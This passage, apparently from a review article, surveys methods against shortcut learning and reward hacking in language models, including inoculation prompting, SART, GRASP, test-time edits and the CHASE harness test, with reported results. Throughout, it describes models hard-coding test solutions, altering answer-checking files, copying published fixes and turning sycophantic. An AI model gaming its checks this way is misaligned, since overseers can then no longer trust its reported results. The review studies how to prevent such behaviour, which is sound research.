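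Africa and Holmes repeated the task in 2026 with three much larger models and three training runs for each. Their version, stratified inoculation prompting, combines inoculated examples with clean ones.

| | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-4-31B | OLMo-3.1-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No request to cheat** | | | |
| Hard-coded solutions, ordinary fine-tuning | 96.3% | 98.5% | 87.1% |
| Hard-coded solutions, stratified inoculation | 4.9% | 5.3% | 5.7% |
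| Correct solutions, stratified inoculation | 65.4% | 67.0% | 60.3% |
| **Prompt asks for cheating** | | | |
| Hard-coded solutions, original model | 31.5% | 96.9% | 40.1% |
| Hard-coded solutions, stratified inoculation | 75.6% | 80.1% | 80.9% |

The clean examples probably account for some of the fall from over 87% to about 5%, because they show the model honest solutions under ordinary prompts. The original form of inoculation does not include such examples.

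The last two rows show that inoculation hides the behaviour without removing it. When asked to hard-code solutions, two of the three models did so far more often than before fine-tuning. This may not matter for code, since a user who asks for a hard-coded answer presumably wants one. But Africa and Holmes found the same pattern with reckless advice and broader misbehaviour.

Their remedy replaces the English instruction with a new token that users can't type. With this token, Qwen hard-coded solutions in response to 29.7% of requests to cheat, Gemma 73.7% and OLMo 10.4%. The rates of hard-coding without such a request stayed about the same. The remedy failed on sycophancy and harassment.

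### Inoculation in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers and training reinforces those that earn a high reward. Reward hacking means earning a high reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. Inoculation is harder to use here because an instruction to cheat can also change which answers the model produces.

*Countdown-Code* (2026) tested inoculation on arithmetic puzzles in which the model could either solve the puzzle or alter the file that checks its answer. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B altered the file in nearly every training attempt with the inoculation prompt, but almost never did so once the prompt was removed. However, a model that cheats on nearly every attempt gets little practice at solving puzzles, so a low cheating rate without the prompt does not show that it learned the task.

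*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) found a much weaker effect on coding tasks. Without a correction, the model cheated 49.8% of the time under the system prompt used in training. With inoculation, it cheated 23.3% to 45.1% of the time across four system prompts, with uncertainties of 10 to 17 points. Africa and Holmes cite another 2026 study that also found only partial protection. Inoculation's success on fixed examples is therefore not enough reason to rely on it in reinforcement learning.

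The developer also has to describe the unwanted behaviour. In one prompt, *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) lists particular hacks, such as ending the program before any test can fail, and then asks the model to hack whenever it can. Such a list can only include hacks someone has already thought of.

### Changing the gradients of suspicious examples

Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models*, try to correct shortcuts without a description. Their method, Shortcut-Aware Reasoning Training (SART), examines each example's gradient, which gives the direction in which that example would change the model's weights. It treats an example as suspicious on two grounds:

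- Its gradient has a low cosine similarity, A, to the average gradient on validation data that follow the true rule.
- A large share of its gradient, R, comes from the final answer instead of the reasoning before it.

With the chosen settings, the score and the example's weight in training are

S = max(0, 0.3 − A) + max(0, R − 0.5)

weight = exp(−3S)

For an example with A = −0.1 and R = 0.8, S is 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7 and the weight is about 0.12. SART also changes the direction of suspicious gradients. If A is below 0.3, it removes the part of the gradient that lies along the validation gradient. If R is above 0.5, it halves the part that comes from the answer.

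Removing the part of an example's gradient that lies along the validation gradient makes sense when the two gradients conflict. If the validation gradient is (1, 0), an example with gradient (−2, 3) becomes (0, 3) and no longer moves the model away from the true rule. But an example with gradient (1, 4) has a cosine similarity of only 0.24 to the validation gradient, so it becomes (0, 4) and loses the part that would have helped. Cao and colleagues don't explain why removing that part should be useful.

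The experiments with SART used three synthetic tasks with 2,000 training examples each. In one, the model decides whether two numbers add up to at least 10, and the shortcut is to check whether the first number is at least 5. The table shows average accuracy on test examples where the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

| Method | Accuracy when the shortcut misleads |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 19.4% |
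| JTT | 19.0% |
| Group DRO | 36.0% |
| Removing examples with a harmful estimated influence | 47.7% |
| Removing examples that the model finds easy early on | 54.6% |
| SART | 87.9% |

The other six baselines scored between 16.7% and 34.9%. SART's two parts scored about 40% each when used separately, so most of the gain came from combining them. Cao and colleagues report a lead of 40 points, but they compare SART with the baseline that did best on clean examples. SART beats the best baseline score in this column by 33 points.

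The result is weaker than it looks. SART uses 500 validation examples that follow the true rule, a quarter of the size of its training set. A developer who had these examples could train on them, as DFR does with balanced data, but none of the eleven baselines does this. The score also seems unstable, because the paper reports 74.2% for the same settings in its comparison of settings and doesn't explain the difference.

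The training data are also unusual in that the shortcut rule determines the labels of 70% of the examples and the true rule 30%. This suggests that most training labels are wrong wherever the rules disagree. SART may therefore work partly by discounting wrong labels, which is a different task from ignoring a feature that accompanies correct labels. The model has 3.2 million parameters, and those in the inoculation studies are hundreds to thousands of times larger.

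### Removing an unnamed feature during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can also teach it a trait that affects its answers to unrelated questions. For example, a model trained to write insecure code may start giving harmful answers about other subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a form of shortcut learning, because all the training examples share a malicious persona that the coding task doesn't require.

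Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), an earlier method used for comparison, removes the unwanted trait from the model's internal activations during training. Like P-ClArC, it needs a known direction and may remove information that the task requires.

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues' own method, GRASP, looks for the direction in the changes that fine-tuning makes to the weights:

1. Fine-tune the model normally, using LoRA, which learns a small update to each weight matrix instead of changing the whole matrix.
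2. For each matrix, find the strongest single pattern in the update. A pattern consists of an input direction v and an output direction u, which come from a singular value decomposition.
3. Discard the updates and fine-tune again from the start. At each step, replace the gradient g of each matrix with g − (uᵀgv)uvᵀ.

The last step stops training from strengthening the pattern but does not remove any component the original model already had along it. For instance, if u and v both point along the first coordinate, the formula sets the top-left entry of the gradient to zero and leaves the other entries unchanged.

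GRASP can be used without naming the trait, but it relies on the trait producing the strongest consistent pattern in the update. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues argue that this holds when the task is varied and the trait is surprising to the original model. If the task itself produces the strongest pattern, GRASP could suppress the task. The researchers chose datasets on which their assumptions seemed plausible, so the results do not show how often the assumptions hold elsewhere.

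A 32-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on insecure code answered eight general questions, 100 times each. The training task is to write insecure code, so a higher score in the last column means the model learned the task better.

| Method | Misaligned answers among coherent ones | Insecure code on the task |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.0% | 93.9% |
| CAFT, directions from principal components | 0.5% | 84.8% |
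| CAFT, directions from a sparse autoencoder | 2.4% | 87.3% |
| GRASP | 0.0% | 92.3% |

GRASP beat both versions of CAFT on both measures and learned the task almost as well as ordinary fine-tuning. A version that used a labelled direction instead was less stable, and its rate of misaligned answers rose from 0.6% after one pass through the data to 3.3% after two. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues think the model had learned to represent the persona along other directions.

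They also fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model on subtly wrong medical advice. GRASP reduced the rate of misaligned answers to general questions from 2.7% to 0.5%, while their version of CAFT reduced it to 1.3%. GRASP's fivefold reduction was from roughly 20 answers to 4.

The third test of GRASP used financial advice from Reddit in which 70% of the posts leaned to the political right. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the probability of a right-leaning answer on unrelated political topics from 33.6% to 47.3%. GRASP limited this probability to 39.7%, compared with 45.9% for the paper's version of CAFT. The model trained with GRASP also gave better financial advice than the one trained with ordinary fine-tuning, scoring 0.99 out of 5 against 0.77, but all the fine-tuned models did worse than the original model, which scored 1.69.

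These tests measure whether a trait spreads to other subjects rather than accuracy when a spurious feature points to the wrong answer, so GRASP's results can't be compared directly with those on the review task.

### Editing the input at test time

A developer who can't retrain a model can still change its input. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) make a copy of each input for every value of the spurious feature, run the model on all the copies and average its predictions.

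Suppose a model must tell attorneys from paralegals by their biographies, and 95% of the attorneys in the training data are men while 95% of the paralegals are women. In Matton and colleagues' theory, a fully trained model multiplies the odds of "attorney" by 19 for a man and divides them by 19 for a woman. If a biography fits both jobs equally well, the model gives "attorney" a probability of 95% when the biography is written about a man and 5% when it is rewritten about a woman. Averaging the two predictions gives 50%, whichever version was the original.

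Averaging removes the effect of gender but distorts the probabilities. If the right probability is 90%, the two versions give 99.4% and 32.1%, which average to 65.8%. This biography still ranks above the first one. Matton and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, fixed weights always preserve the best possible ranking. They also propose weighting each version by the probability the model assigns to its text, which can correct the distorted probabilities. A procedure called Select-CTTA chooses between these weights and equal ones without labelled data.

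The experiments covered six models with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters. In the second task, a model judges whether a mathematical solution is correct, and the spurious feature is an inserted sentence giving the user's opinion. The main test sets reverse the correlation between the spurious feature and the label. AUROC measures how well a model ranks positive examples above negative ones, and random guessing scores 50%.

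| AUROC | Mathematics | Occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on biased data, no correction | 6.2% | 27.1% |
| Fine-tuned on biased data, Select-CTTA | 72.5% | 93.0% |
| Fine-tuned on balanced data | 68.8% | 93.8% |
| Not fine-tuned, no correction | 11.3% | 76.2% |
| Not fine-tuned, Select-CTTA | 60.9% | 79.2% |

The fine-tuned rows come from models trained to predict both the text and the label. When models were trained to predict only the label, Select-CTTA scored 67.6% on mathematics, well below the 79.1% from training on balanced data, so it doesn't always match retraining.

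The models without fine-tuning provide the more useful evidence, because nobody had trained the shortcut into them for the experiment. They already tended to agree with the user's opinion, and averaging over different opinions reduced this tendency, although the gain on occupation was only 3 points.

The method requires the developer to know the spurious feature and all its values, and to change it without changing anything else. In the mathematics task, a simple program can swap one sentence for another. In the occupation task, Matton and colleagues used Claude Opus to edit the biographies. A developer with access to such a model might do better to use it to predict the occupation directly, just as a developer using CFKD could use the teacher instead of the student.

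### Finding the feature automatically

Inoculation and test-time edits both need someone to describe the spurious feature. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) uses a language model to do this. The language model reads unlabelled examples and proposes surface patterns, such as a negation word, each written as a test a program can run. UNMASK keeps only the patterns that are associated with a label in both of two separate parts of the data. It then edits each pattern out of some examples without changing their meaning, and checks whether the classifier's prediction shifts.

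This last check matters because a model may ignore a correlation in its training data. On MultiNLI, UNMASK confirmed that BERT relied on nine of ten patterns, while RoBERTa, a similar model, relied on six. Using the confirmed patterns as group labels for DFR raised accuracy by up to 12.6 points on HANS, a test in which word overlap is often misleading. On CivilComments, DFR reached a worst-group accuracy of 70.1% with these labels, the same as with human labels. Both models are old and small by current standards, and UNMASK can find only patterns that a short program can recognise.

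### Shortcuts in the software around an agent

An agent is a language model that can use tools, such as file search. The prompts, memory and code that control those tools form its harness. Developers increasingly use other models to improve the harness by trial and error, so the harness can acquire a shortcut even if the agent's weights never change.

*Bad Genius* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test for this called Syn-Ledger. Each of its 320 tasks asks for a calculation from twelve financial documents. Two contain the evidence, and the other ten are distractors with, for example, the wrong year or a cancelled record. Five features of each document can vary without changing its content: its file name, folder depth, search rank, format, and whether the important records come first.

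In the released version, seven-eighths of the evidence documents have the more convenient value of each feature, such as a short file name or a high search rank. In the neutral version, the features carry no information about which documents contain the evidence. Testing a model on held-out tasks from the released version would not reveal a shortcut, because those tasks have the same pattern.

Zhu and colleagues' method, CHASE, uses two models. One edits the harness to raise its score. The other looks for a change in how the tasks are presented that leaves every task intact but reduces the improvement. If the change also reduces the improvement on new tasks, later versions of the harness must keep most of their gains under it. Zhu and colleagues measured accuracy on 208 held-out tasks, with three attempts at each.

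| Harness | Released version | Neutral version |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | 81.9% | 15.2% |
| HarnessEvolve, which optimises on the released version | 93.6% | 18.3% |
| Best of several candidates on the neutral version | 83.0% | 32.7% |
| CHASE | 87.2% | 38.3% |

HarnessEvolve gained 11.7 points on the released version but only 3.0 on the neutral one, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. CHASE gained 5.3 points on the released version and 23.1 on the neutral one, although it was developed without the neutral version.

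The initial harness's fall from 81.9% to 15.2% reflects both reliance on a shortcut and a harder task. The agent can open files only six times per task and sees half a document each time, so it can't read all twelve documents. The neutral version often places evidence where it takes more steps to find, which would make it harder even for an agent that ignored file names. Comparing the harnesses is more informative because they all have the same limits.

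Results on realistic tasks are less clear. On 21 software-repair tasks, changing the format of the instructions and tool output cut HarnessEvolve's gain from 8.6 points to 3.8 and CHASE's from 11.4 to 10.5. With so few tasks, these differences are uncertain. On questions about US Treasury documents, Zhu and colleagues also reversed the order of table columns, a change CHASE had not seen. The CHASE harness and the initial one then both scored 67.1%, but CHASE had led by only 0.9 points before the change.

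### Exploits that were absent from training

Fixes for reward hacking also need to be tested on new exploits, since a fix that stops a model from editing one test file may not stop it from finding another loophole. Many papers report results only for exploits that were available during training. For example, *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* penalises changes in how the model predicts the prompt's text, so the developer doesn't have to describe any exploit. The hacking rate stayed below 3% on three tasks where it reached up to 100% under ordinary training. This result is promising, but it doesn't show what a trained model would do when faced with a new loophole.

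*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) tests transfer between three kinds of hacking: sycophancy, needlessly long answers and cheating on code. The behaviour transferred, as training a model only to cheat on code raised its sycophancy from 36.2% to 58.7%. Detectors transferred less reliably, with an AUROC of 75% to 77% between sycophancy and length but only 55% to 62% to or from code cheating. The fix worked well on all three kinds after training on all three, so this result does not show whether it would work on an unseen kind.

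Unseen exploits are a practical problem for developers of large models. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a model trained to repair software, describes agents that looked up the published fix instead of working out their own. The developers searched for other exploits and found many that had not appeared in training and that their safeguards did not cover.

### How far the results carry over to frontier models

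The methods differ in what they require and in the size of the models behind the evidence.

| Method | What the developer must know or have | Models tested |
|---|---|---|
| Inoculation prompting | A description of the unwanted behaviour | 2 to about 47 billion parameters, and GPT-4.1 |
| SART | Validation examples that follow the true rule | 3.2 million parameters |
| CAFT | A direction that represents the unwanted trait | 32 billion parameters |
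| GRASP | No description, but the trait must dominate the weight update | 1.5 and 32 billion parameters |
| Test-time edits | The feature, all its values and a way to change it | 1.5 to 12 billion parameters |
| CHASE | Which changes in presentation leave the task intact | Several agents, including GPT-5.4 |

Inoculation has the best evidence at larger scales. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers that were both in Spanish and in capitals. After inoculation against Spanish, it answered in English and still often used capitals. Africa and Holmes report that Anthropic used inoculation in training Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview. This shows the method is practical for frontier models, but we can't tell how much it helped without a comparison to the same models trained with no inoculation.

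Frontier models also go through extensive reinforcement learning, where the evidence for inoculation is mixed. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which had such training, hacked substantially more often than its sibling model DeepSeek-V3 on identical tasks. A correction that works on a fixed set of examples therefore still needs testing in reinforcement learning, which produces much of the problem.

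Injected cues make corrections look easier than they probably are in practice. An ambiance tag or an inserted opinion is simple to describe, and a program can often remove it. An agent that finds a published solution online leaves no such marker in its training data, and its developers may not know what to look for. Results from injected cues are good evidence that a correction can work once someone has identified the shortcut, but weak evidence that it will protect a frontier model from a shortcut nobody has noticed.
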